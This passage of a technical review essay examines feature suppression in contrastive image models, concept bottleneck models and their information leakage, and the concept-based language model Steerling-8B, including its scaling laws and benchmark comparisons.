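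Their own method trains several networks in turn. Each new network compares only images that the earlier ones grouped together, so it must find other differences. Joining the representations of three networks gave 87% for the photograph and 99% for the digit. This uses more resources than a single network has, so it does not show that one network could do as well. In a longer series, the network that finally learned to recognise the photographs was worse at digits when tested alone.

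Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, a contrastive model that learns to match images with captions. They used a benchmark of image pairs that CLIP tends to confuse, such as a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right. The original model scored 20.0% on average. After one more stage of training, a model of the same size scored 29.6%, and joining the representations from all four stages gave 32.6%. But the orientation score fell from 26.7% to 13.3% after the extra stage, and was 6.7% for the joined representations. The orientation scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so the drop from 26.7% to 6.7% may amount to only three test items.

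### Whether the networks lacked room

The network trained with labels had the same design as the SimCLR network and recognised both sizes of digit, so the design had enough capacity to learn both. Chen and colleagues also gave their probes only one digit at a time, so the SimCLR network missed the small digit because it had not learned to recognise digits of that size, rather than because the large digit crowded it out of the representation during the test.

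To test the effect of width directly, Li and colleagues varied the number of dimensions in SimCLR's representation. Each image showed a handwritten digit on a photograph of an object. Digit accuracy was 16.0% with 512 dimensions and 15.8% with 1,024.

Adding a reconstruction loss to MoCo, a contrastive method, raised digit accuracy from 15.7% to 88.3% and lowered background accuracy from 48.5% to 46.5%. The researchers hid patches of each image and trained a decoder to restore them from the representation, alongside the contrastive task. They used the decoder only during training, so the finished network had no more parameters than before. Nearly all the loss of digit information was therefore a side effect of the contrastive training.

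The two-point drop in background accuracy could be displacement, but a shortage of dimensions is unlikely to be the cause, because doubling the dimensions from 512 to 1,024 with the reconstruction loss only raised background accuracy from 46.3% to 46.5%.

Pictures of faces gave a similar result. Contrastive methods learned to distinguish ethnicity almost as well as a network trained on that label, but did much worse on age and gender. The reconstruction loss raised gender accuracy from 78.6% with the best contrastive method to 87.2%, and age accuracy from 44.5% to 50.0%, while ethnicity accuracy fell by about one point.

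Extra dimensions can fail to help because training may leave them unused. If a network has found the best solution with a small number of dimensions, adding dimensions filled with zeros changes none of the similarities, so the loss stays the same. Li and colleagues prove that the gradient is also zero at this point, so gradient descent leaves the new dimensions at zero. Even the lowest possible loss hardly falls beyond about 200 dimensions.

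Robinson and colleagues prove a more general result for uniformly distributed features when the number of candidates is unlimited. For any such feature, a network that represents it and a network that suppresses it can both reach the lowest possible loss. Unlike the information bottleneck, the contrastive loss does not penalize extra information, but representing that information may not lower the loss.

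In some cases, a model does drop features because it has too few dimensions to represent them all. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) analysed a linear network with this limitation. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights keeps the features that vary most and drops the others. They argue that gradient descent tends to find such simple solutions. They also trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 photographs with two random bits attached. Accuracy on the ten categories rose from 34% in the narrowest network to 77% in the widest. Some of this gain may be unrelated to suppression, because wider networks also have more parameters and are usually more accurate.

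Xue and colleagues prove that even when the representation has unlimited width, the simplest solution can drop the wanted feature if the random alterations disturb it more than they disturb an irrelevant one. In their experiments with handwritten digits, wider representations reduced suppression when there were few random bits but did not solve the problem when there were 15.

### Broad categories at the expense of narrow ones

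A developer who strengthens a concept chooses it in advance, unlike the shortcuts these networks learned on their own. Xue and colleagues also studied this case, using labels for the chosen concept. They used CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrow categories of photograph grouped into 20 broad ones, and trained a network to represent images from the same broad category similarly. For the first 200 passes through the data, the narrow categories also became easier to read from the network's representations. They then became harder to read, while accuracy on the broad categories did not fall.

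In a simplified linear model, some solutions with the lowest loss still distinguish the narrow categories in new images, but the one with the smallest weights does not. Adding the ordinary contrastive loss, which trains the network to distinguish every image from every other, raised accuracy on the narrow categories from 26% to 41%.

In another test, with a random bit attached to each photograph, the combined loss gave 36% on the narrow categories and 64% on the broad ones. The labels alone gave 28% and 61%, and ordinary contrastive learning gave 34% and 52%. The network could therefore keep more of the narrow categories without giving up the broad ones.

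### Representations matched to human judgements

Image models often don't group objects the way people do. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one that fits least with the other two. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the image models they tested picked the cat, because they relied more on features such as background colour and texture.

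Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used such choices to reorganise the representations of already trained models. Their data came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 images. They took a model's odd one out to be the image outside the pair with the most similar representations.

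They then replaced each representation x with

x′ = Wx + b

where W is a square matrix and b a list of constants. They trained W and b to make people's choices as probable as possible, using

P(a and b are the closest pair) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

where S_ab is the similarity of images a and b after the transformation. The naive version of the method added only a penalty on the size of the entries in W. This penalty shrinks any direction that does not help to predict the human choices. The images in each set of three were random, so people mostly had to distinguish broad categories such as animals and tools. Differences between breeds of dog, for example, had little effect on the training loss.

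The protective version, gLocal, penalised W for departing from a matrix that only rescales the whole representation. A second loss compared each ImageNet photograph's similarities to all the other photographs before and after the transformation, with most weight on its near neighbours. The table shows the results for a large CLIP model. The few-shot test trains a linear classifier on five labelled examples per category, and anomaly detection means spotting images that do not belong to a given category.

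| Measure | Original | Naive version | Protective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on the odd one out | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Images whose nearest neighbour stayed the same | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection (AUC) | 0.902 | 0.928 | 0.952 |

The naive version lowered few-shot accuracy by 20 points. The protective version reached almost the same agreement with people, in the same 768 dimensions, while few-shot accuracy rose. The naive version's loss was therefore a side effect of its method and wasn't necessary for that agreement. Strictly speaking, the naive version may not have erased any information, because another matrix can undo W unless W reduces some direction to zero. But it is hard for a classifier to use directions that W has made very short when it has only five examples per category.

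Two other CLIP models showed the same pattern in few-shot accuracy. The naive version lowered it by 12 and 20 points, and the protective version raised it by 2 and 1. The naive version did less harm to anomaly detection, which it improved in two of the three models.

The original models still had room to improve on these tasks, so the average gains could hide a small displacement. The protective version helped most with broad categories. On the two datasets with the finest distinctions, it lowered few-shot accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points in two of the CLIP models. In models trained only to classify ImageNet photographs, it improved few-shot accuracy on two datasets of broad categories but had almost no effect on the others.

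To check that the gains came from the human judgements, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the training with answers that deliberately differed from people's choices. This either left the representation unchanged or made the models substantially worse.

### The same approach on a larger scale

The transformation changes only a finished model's output. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues changed the models' weights in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). *Nature* published the work in 2025. Training directly on THINGS would have been risky because the dataset has so few images. Lampinen and Greff report that powerful models quickly overfit to these images and forget many of their earlier skills.

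The researchers therefore trained a transformation on top of one large model and left that model's own weights unchanged. This "teacher" then judged sets of three images drawn from more than a million ImageNet photographs. Finally, they trained other models to reproduce its judgements, including how certain it was, with this loss:

mismatch with the teacher + λ × (squared distance from the original weights)

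The second term limits how far training can move a model from what it has already learned. On a new test of broad distinctions, the models' agreement with people rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. Individual people agreed with the majority 62% of the time. Agreement on fine distinctions within a category also rose in most models.

The models also improved on other tasks. With one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. All the models improved on four tests that used images from different subcategories than the training images. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. These results come from the whole procedure, so they do not show how much the penalty on weight changes contributed.

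In both lines of research, how much other information the models kept depended largely on whether the training objective protected it. The kind of protection also mattered. Training a model to restore hidden patches favours information that affects many pixels, and the local loss in the 2023 experiment protected similarities among ImageNet photographs. Neither directly protects details that cover few pixels or rarely appear in the training images.

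## Image classifiers that must decide through named concepts

The image models in the previous section could keep any information that their training did not discourage. A concept bottleneck model allows much less. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built classifiers in two parts. The first part, g, gives an image x a score on each of a list of labelled concepts. The second part, f, computes the answer from those scores and never receives the image itself:

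answer = f(g(x))

Some image classifiers score named concepts and then compute an answer from those scores. Some have graded arthritis in x-rays from concepts such as "bone spurs", and others have identified birds from attributes such as wing colour. A user can see which concepts led to an answer, correct a wrong score and have the model recompute the answer. Steerling-8B, a language model built around 33,000 concepts, has the same basic design.

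### When a loss is certain

Suppose an image can belong to any of eight equally likely classes, and the concept layer consists of two yes-or-no concepts. The layer then has four possible states, and f gives one answer for each, so f can be right about at most four of the eight classes. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 50%, however good g and f are. A side channel, which is a path to the output that bypasses the named concepts, can remove this limit. If the two concepts divide the classes into four pairs, one bit in the side channel can distinguish the two classes in each pair and raise accuracy to 100%.

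Any two-bit layer has the same limit, with or without named concepts, so the concepts displace nothing here. A three-bit layer can distinguish all eight classes. If two of its bits have to represent the concepts above, the third can still separate the pairs, so accuracy stays at 100%. But if one bit has to represent a concept unrelated to the classes, such as whether the photograph is blurred, only two bits remain for the classes, and this displacement lowers the best possible accuracy to 50%.

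A strict bottleneck loses any information about the answer that the concepts do not contain. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this loss as I(Y;X|C), the number of bits the image X adds about the answer Y when the concepts C are already known. In the eight-class example, the answer takes 3 bits and the concepts supply 2, so 1 bit is missing. If I(Y;X|C) is zero, the list of concepts is complete, and a strict bottleneck need not reduce accuracy.

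The models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* were about as accurate as standard networks. For bird classification, this is less surprising than it sounds, because the true concepts fully determine the species. The photographs come from CUB, a dataset of 200 species, and in Koh and colleagues' version each species has its own fixed profile of 112 yes-or-no concepts.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measured how accuracy changes when the list of concepts is shorter. They trained f on the true concept labels, so errors by g did not affect the results. f identified 100% of the birds with all the concepts, but 83.6% after they removed a large share of the concepts. On a set of skin-lesion images, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 84.0%.

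### Extra information in the concept scores

Real models often lose less than this because a concept score is usually a continuous number, such as a probability, and can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. In the eight-class example, g could score the first concept 0.9 for one member of each pair and 0.8 for the other when the concept is present, and 0.1 or 0.2 when it is absent. Rounding the score still gives the correct concept label, but f can use the exact scores to distinguish all eight classes. Researchers call it leakage when the scores contain information that the concept labels do not.

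Ordinary training encourages leakage. Developers often train g and f together with the loss

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

The first term rewards g for passing on anything that helps f. Parisini and colleagues demonstrated this leakage with two artificial concepts and an answer that was "yes" if at least one was present. At λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept resembled the answer more than the concept. At λ = 1, the scores still contained extra structure, but the model identified the concept about as accurately as a model without leakage, so concept accuracy is a poor test for leakage.

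Raising λ reduced leakage in their experiments but did not eliminate it. An incomplete list of concepts made leakage worse in 14 of 15 comparisons, as one would expect, since the extra information then has more to contribute.

### A penalty on everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models never had a bottleneck, because ordinary training does not penalise this extra information. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds such a penalty. It pulls each component towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, so any other variation raises the loss. The model also adds random noise to the components, which blurs small differences between them.

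To measure leakage, the researchers left some attributes off the concept list and estimated how much the layer reduced uncertainty about them, beyond the reduction from the concepts themselves. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the strictest version of the remedy. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of simple objects, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strictest | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strictest |
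|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts were other properties that give little information about shape, so the ordinary models could be nearly perfect only because of leakage. Two other designs, which pass only yes-or-no values to f, scored 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D, so the strictest model's accuracy is probably close to the highest these concepts allow. The remedy lowered the accuracy of the concept predictions by at most half a point on any dataset. Almudévar and colleagues regard the lower task accuracy as a sign that the answers depend less on information outside the concepts, not as a defect.

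The accuracy losses on photographs are harder to interpret. On CUB, a milder penalty left accuracy almost unchanged at 77.4% and reduced leakage from 3.8% to 2.8%, but that reduction is no larger than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, even the strictest penalty removed little of the leakage and still lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, so that drop does not measure how much accuracy a layer without leakage would lose.

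### Training on shuffled concept labels

A more direct test is to make the concept labels meaningless. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random, left the correct answers unchanged, and retrained several models. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

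A hard model, which passes only yes-or-no values to f, fell from 62.0% with the true labels to 1.0% with shuffled ones. A "label-free" model scored 65.3% with shuffled labels and 64.8% with the true ones. For this type of model, a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP scores how well each one matches an image, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The concept layer computes 892 continuous numbers, each a weighted sum of features from an already trained image network. That many sums can preserve most of the information in the features, whatever names the developers give them.

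Park had to switch off a filter that would have removed every concept from the label-free model, so a developer using the standard method would have noticed a problem. But the label-free model's accuracy also dropped sharply when Park replaced its concept scores with typical values for the correct labels. The hard model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1% when it received the correct concepts.

A model that passes only yes-or-no values can be nearly as accurate as one that passes continuous scores. In another of Park's comparisons, which used smaller image networks, the hard model was less accurate than the model with continuous scores by 0.3 points on CUB, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Park's own model also passes yes-or-no values to f, but it learns which concepts tend to occur together, such as black wings and a black body. It was more accurate than the model with continuous scores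 by 4.8, 1.9 and 0.7 points on the same three datasets, and its accuracy fell to 1.0% in the shuffled test on CIFAR-100. Predicting the same list of concepts in a better way more than made up for the hard model's disadvantage, which suggests that the disadvantage was a side effect.

### How much models rely on a side channel

Some designs deliberately include a side channel to make up for missing concepts. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measured how much such models depend on it. They ran each model on every image twice, once normally and once with the side channel set to a value that did not depend on the image. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the model gave the same answer both times.

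Two models can be equally accurate and have very different scores. In the eight-class example, a model that uses the side channel only for the missing bit keeps its answer for 50% of images when the channel is fixed, so its score is 50%. Another model could encode the class entirely in a three-bit side channel and ignore the concepts. It would also be 100% accurate, but with the channel fixed it would give the same answer to every image, so its score would be 12.5%.

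When Debot and Marra trained models only for accuracy, the models relied heavily on the side channel even when they did not need it. In one task, each input showed two handwritten digits, the concepts were the digits, and the answer was their sum. The digits completely determine the sum, but models with a flexible f still used the side channel. When Debot and Marra added a penalty on the difference between the outputs of the two runs, these models reached high accuracy almost without using the side channel, so their earlier reliance on it was avoidable.

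Models with a linear f were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, because no weighted sum of the concepts can solve the task. Nor can a weighted sum solve the earlier task of picking out texts that mention exactly one of two drugs. There, a side channel could supply the missing combinations, "A but not B" and "B but not A", even though it would add no information to the concepts. Parisini and colleagues tested a linear f without a side channel on three artificial tasks that the concepts fully determined. Even with the true concepts, f was right only 69 to 86% of the time.

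A model that applied learned logical rules to the digits also failed at first. When Debot and Marra gave it rules extracted from decision trees, it became almost perfectly accurate and hardly relied on the side channel. The concepts had been sufficient, but the original rule-learning method had not learned rules that used them.

Another experiment used 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The concepts were attributes such as blond hair, and the tasks included judging whether a person was young. These concepts are not sufficient for the tasks, so some accuracy has to depend on the side channel. The most accurate linear model trained with the penalty scored 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it, and gave much more weight to concepts such as grey hair. Relying less on the side channel therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.19 percentage points, but removing it entirely could lower accuracy more.

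### Whether leakage is a fault

Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage defeats the purpose of the concepts. In their example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model stores clues about the spread in its score for the tumour's appearance, a doctor who checks the concepts cannot see the real reason for the recommendation. Correcting the score could also change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the tumour's appearance.

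Parisini and colleagues are particularly critical of concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score. Earlier experiments had removed up to 90% of the concepts from such models on CUB with almost no effect on accuracy, so their accuracy evidently does not depend on having a good list of concepts. Parisini and colleagues advise developers to first train a flexible classifier f on the true concepts. If f is not accurate enough and no further concepts are available, they consider the task unsuitable for this kind of model.

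Espinosa Zarlenga replies that incomplete lists are normal, so this advice would rule out most practical uses. People seldom know in advance every concept a task will need, and labelling them is expensive. He accepts that leakage can do harm, but calls it benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and each concept stays in a known part of the representation, so that a user can correct it without disturbing the rest.

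To encourage this, he adds a training term that measures the error on the answer when all the concepts have their true values. Since f already receives the correct concepts, g can reduce this error only by supplying information the concepts lack. He tested the method on CUB, using a model with only 22 concepts and 500 additional unnamed activations. The model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and recognised the concepts almost equally well, with an average AUC of 0.937 against 0.939. It also improved when users corrected its concepts.

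Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two training runs of the model without leakage. When he left out the new training term, only 2.0 were the same. He concludes that a model with benign leakage uses its concepts in much the same way as a model without leakage.

The comparison of weights supports a weaker conclusion, because five hundred small weights can together have a large effect. The 26-point difference in accuracy suggests that the unnamed activations decide many of the answers. This could be true even of a model that responds well to corrections, since, as Debot and Marra point out, a model can use its concepts extensively and still depend on its side channel. In the biopsy example, a doctor would need to know whether the recommendation for a particular patient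 depends on something outside the concepts. Running the model again with the side channel fixed would give some indication, but only if the extra information is kept separate from the concept scores.

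## Steerling-8B, a language model built around 33,000 concepts

A language model would lose far more than an image classifier if it had to make predictions using only named concepts, because no list of concepts covers everything that helps to predict text. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, tried to avoid this problem with Steerling-8B. It trained the model, which has about 8 billion parameters, to represent 33,732 labelled concepts from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), who work at Guide Labs, describe the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and conclude that interpretability reduces performance by a "small, fixed" amount that does not grow with scale. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

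### A last layer in three parts

The team built a system called Atlas to label the training text. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, or chunks, and the team grouped the tags into concepts, ranging from broad topics to details of tone. A smaller model then labelled the full training text, which contains about 11 billion chunks and more than a trillion tokens. The labels show which concepts occur in a chunk, but not where.

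Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Instead of always predicting the next token, it fills in hidden tokens in any order within a block of 64, then moves on to the next block. Its main network, the backbone, turns each token into a list h of 4,096 activations. Most language models pass h straight to the output layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B has a concept module in between, which splits h into three parts:

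h = k̂ + û + ε

The module computes the known part, k̂, by estimating how strongly each of the 33,732 labelled concepts is present, multiplying each estimate by that concept's direction, and adding up the results. It computes the unknown part, û, the same way, using 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model forms during training. The residual, ε, is the rest of h. The output layer takes weighted sums, so a user can calculate exactly how much each concept added to a token's score.

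The three parts always add up to h, so when the finished model runs, the output layer receives the same activations as it would without the module, unlike in a strict bottleneck. Any loss must come from how training changes the backbone, or from the parameters and computation the module uses.

Madsen and colleagues write that the module "sidesteps superposition" because each concept has its own direction. But 33,732 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions, so most must overlap with others. If the directions were random and 32 concepts were active at once, reading every concept to within 0.5 would take about 4,000 dimensions by Vompa's formula. That is nearly the whole layer, and much more than strengthening a single concept would take. Representing all these concepts may still displace little, because most of them are topics that a model has to represent anyway to predict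 text.

### Four losses and their gradients

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. The language modelling loss is the error in predicting hidden tokens. The concept loss compares the module's estimates with the labels. Since a label applies to a whole chunk, the module first combines its estimates k for concept c at each hidden token t:

probability that c occurs in the chunk = 1 − Πₜ (1 − k꜀,ₜ)

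One confident estimate is enough to make this probability high. The concept loss is the average error over all 33,732 concepts.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match h − k̂*, where k̂* is what the known part would be if every estimate equalled the true label. The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown part does not repeat what the known part contains.

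The team blocked the gradients of the last two losses so that these losses updated only the part of the module that computes û. During the main training run, only the language modelling and concept losses could change the backbone. The concept loss therefore acted like a large set of probes added to the training loss, and pushed the backbone to make the labelled concepts readable. In mid-training, a shorter second stage, the team added a term to keep the residual independent of the known part as well.

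Training also sets some of the residual to zero at random, so that the model relies on it less. Because the module's estimates are unreliable at first, training replaces some of them with the true labels, a technique called teacher forcing.

The weight of the concept loss most directly controls how strongly the model represents the concepts. Madsen and colleagues set it to 1 in every run, so their results do not show how much the model would give up at a higher weight. At a weight of 1, the push towards the concepts may have been weak. In the finished model, the concept loss is 0.002, compared with 2.72 nats per token for the language modelling loss, although the size of a loss is only a rough guide to how much it changes a network.

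A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence of accuracy, because nearly all the concepts are absent from any given chunk. If each chunk had 10 labels spread evenly across the concepts, a model that always predicted the average frequency would have a loss of 0.0027. *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts in new text, which is a better indication of accuracy.

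### Matched models with and without the module

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of smaller models on the same data. Two were autoregressive, which means that they predict the next token from the previous ones, and two were diffusion models. One family of each type had the concept module. For several compute budgets, the researchers trained models of four to six sizes, giving the smaller ones more text, and estimated the lowest loss that each budget allowed. They then fitted a power law to these losses, with C as the number of arithmetic operations in training:

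lowest loss = a · C^α

A second formula, fitted to models of all sizes, adds a loss floor, which is the loss it predicts for unlimited parameters and data. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets.

| Family | Exponent α | Drop in loss from ten times the compute | Loss floor, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive, with module | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
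| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with module | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

In both pairs, the fitted slope is steeper with the module, so the loss falls faster, and the intervals for the exponents do not overlap. If these trends continued, the models with the module would eventually overtake the others. Guide Labs' summary of the report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), nevertheless describes these results as "the same slope and a small constant gap".

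The lower floors are very unlikely to be a real benefit of the module, even though they also favor it. With unlimited parameters and data, a plain network could do anything that a network with the module can do, so its lowest possible loss cannot be higher. The intervals for the floors also overlap in both pairs. For the plain diffusion models, the estimated floor ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 nats depending on how the researchers measured the loss.

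Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to the fixed size of the concept library. Every model includes all 33,732 concepts, even if its backbone is small. In the smallest model, the concept module raises the number of parameters from 9 million to 83 million. By the researchers' formula for compute, the module accounts for about two thirds of the computation in that model, a quarter in a model with a 200-million-parameter backbone, and 4% in one with a 5.7-billion-parameter backbone.

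The exponents give a rough estimate of how much this overhead raises the loss. For a plain autoregressive model, losing a quarter of its compute would raise the loss by a little under 2%, or about 0.05 nats at a loss of 3. Losing 4% would raise it by less than 0.3%. The overhead's effect shrinks as the backbone grows, which makes the slope look steeper, but this effect isn't caused by a shortage of room in the representation.

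The module's effect on the best model size also varies with compute. With ten times the compute, the best autoregressive model grows 3.4-fold without the module and 4.2-fold with it. The best diffusion model grows 4.3-fold without the module and 3.2-fold with it.

Madsen and colleagues show the gap in loss at equal compute only in a graph and don't give numbers. The plain models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and the models with the module used between 10¹⁹ and about 3 × 10²⁰. The two ranges overlap over roughly a factor of ten, much less than the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues say the comparison covers. The gap shows no sign of growing with compute within that overlap, but the overlap is too narrow to establish that the gap stays constant.

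The company had already made a similar claim in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which compared models of three sizes in each family and called interpretability a "fixed tax". Average scores on five benchmarks were nearly the same with and without the module, especially in the larger models. That version of the module had no residual, so the output layer received only the known and unknown parts.

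In the later experiments, as the models grew, the module detected concepts more accurately and the concepts' directions matched their names better. A language model rated this match from 1 to 5, based on the tokens that each direction promoted most. The larger models therefore did not limit what they gave up by representing the concepts less well. But no single way of dividing a compute budget was best for everything, since larger backbones mainly improved detection and more text mainly improved the match with names.

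### The forecast for the full model

Training Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the matched tests. The formula with a floor, fitted to the smaller diffusion models with the module, predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, 0.11 below the actual loss of 2.72. The simple power law was much less accurate, predicting about 2.25.

This shows that developers can forecast the loss of such a model fairly well. But every model behind the forecast had the module, so the result doesn't show how much the module raises the loss at this size. Measuring that would require training a model of the same size on the same text without the module, which Guide Labs did not do.

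### Clearer concepts at no measurable cost

Some smaller experiments changed only one part of the recipe, so they are better evidence of what a model gives up for clear concepts. In one, Madsen and colleagues trained two versions of a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. Both began with the true labels in place of the module's estimates. One version kept receiving true labels half the time, and the other gradually stopped receiving them. The match between concept directions and names rose to about 3.7 out of 5 in the first version but stalled near 2.6 in the second. Loss and scores on two benchmarks were about the same in both.

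So at this size, the concept directions could become much clearer without a measurable loss elsewhere. But the models may still have had room to improve, which could have hidden a small displacement.

Another experiment trained the full model to respond when someone adds a concept's direction to its activations. Two extra losses rewarded it for detecting the added concept and for producing words that express it. The model scored 1.4 points higher on MMLU and 1.6 points lower on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, than a model trained the same way without these losses. Three other scores differed by less than one point. These differences are between single runs and have no consistent direction.

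### Benchmark scores

The finished module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Madsen and colleagues compared the model with six open models of similar size, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. The last column shows the average over seven tests, including the two shown.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
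| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 45.9% | 13.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2% | 17.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9% | 70.3% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3% | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 65.4% | 48.7% | 60.0% |

The six models average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B's score is about 11% lower in relative terms. This is the basis for the claim that it comes within about 10% of its peers. The gap varies widely between models, as Steerling-8B scores higher than two of them but nearly 16 points lower than OLMo 2.

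These models also differ in training data and architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the module. The closest match is LLaDA, another diffusion model, which was trained with about twice the compute and scores 10 points higher. Its advantage comes mostly from MMLU and mathematics. The two models score about the same on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short descriptions, and Steerling-8B does better on two other tests of common sense and science.

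Madsen and colleagues attribute Steerling-8B's weakness in these areas to other training choices. The main training run hid more and more of each text as it went on, until the model had little context. The MMLU score peaked around the middle of the run and then fell by about a quarter. When the researchers continued training on another 10 billion tokens, the score rose from 29.8% to 41.6% if they varied the hidden share evenly, but fell to 28.0% if they kept hiding most of the text.

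The training text also contained little mathematics or code. After mid-training on 150 billion tokens with more of both, the GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. This recovered much of the missing performance in a model of the same size with the concept module still in place, so the module was probably not the main cause of that part of the loss.

The gap was larger after training to follow instructions. This version of Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests, 26% lower in relative terms than the 45.4% average of five other models. But the tests and the list of models were different from those in the earlier comparison, and the models' training after the main run also differed.

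### How much the unknown part carries

Guide Labs measures how far the model relies on its concepts by their share of each token's score. If K, U and E are the amounts that the known part, the unknown part and the residual add to the score, then

concept contribution = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|)

The average for Steerling-8B after mid-training is 0.876. The measure counts the unknown part as well as the known concepts, so a high score doesn't show that known concepts account for most of each prediction. A model whose known concepts contributed nothing could still score 1 if its unknown part reproduced h completely. The reconstruction loss pushes the unknown part in this direction, since its target is everything in h that the labels leave out.

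Morishige (2026), an outside user, looked at the two parts separately in *Can You See What's Inside?*, running the released model on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". The known concepts accounted for only 7 to 18% of each token, and the unknown concepts for most of the rest. Some of the known concepts made sense, such as one for words like "popular" and "famous" on the token "popular". One sentence is a very small sample, but it shows that the total concept contribution can be high even when the known concepts account for little of it.

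If this split is typical, it is not surprising that the model gives up little by including the module. The unknown part serves the same purpose as the side channels in image classifiers, and so does the residual. If the unknown part were smaller, the residual would be larger, and the output layer would still receive all of h.

Performance did drop when Madsen and colleagues trained a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone without one of these paths, the residual, so that the output layer received only k̂ + û. The loss was higher throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.

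Part of this loss may come from how the team compressed the unknown part. To save parameters, it built every unknown concept's direction from 256 shared directions, although the layer has 2,304 dimensions. The unknown part can therefore vary in only 256 dimensions, and without the residual, the rest of h is lost unless the known concepts represent it. With uncompressed directions, the concept contribution was about 0.90 instead of 0.80, but the researchers did not test that version without the residual. In the earlier models of Ismail and colleagues, leaving out the residual seemed to do little harm.

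When Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, it reported that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the known and unknown parts together contain most of what those tests require. Madsen and colleagues did not try removing the unknown part as well, which would be necessary to measure how well the model performs with the known concepts alone. They only compared three unknown concepts per known concept with five, and found no benefit from the larger number.

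The unknown part contains some recognisable concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, typing errors, numbers written as words, and "you" in six languages. Most of them scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure of coherence, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known concepts. People can interpret these concepts only after the model has formed them, and a developer cannot choose them in advance.

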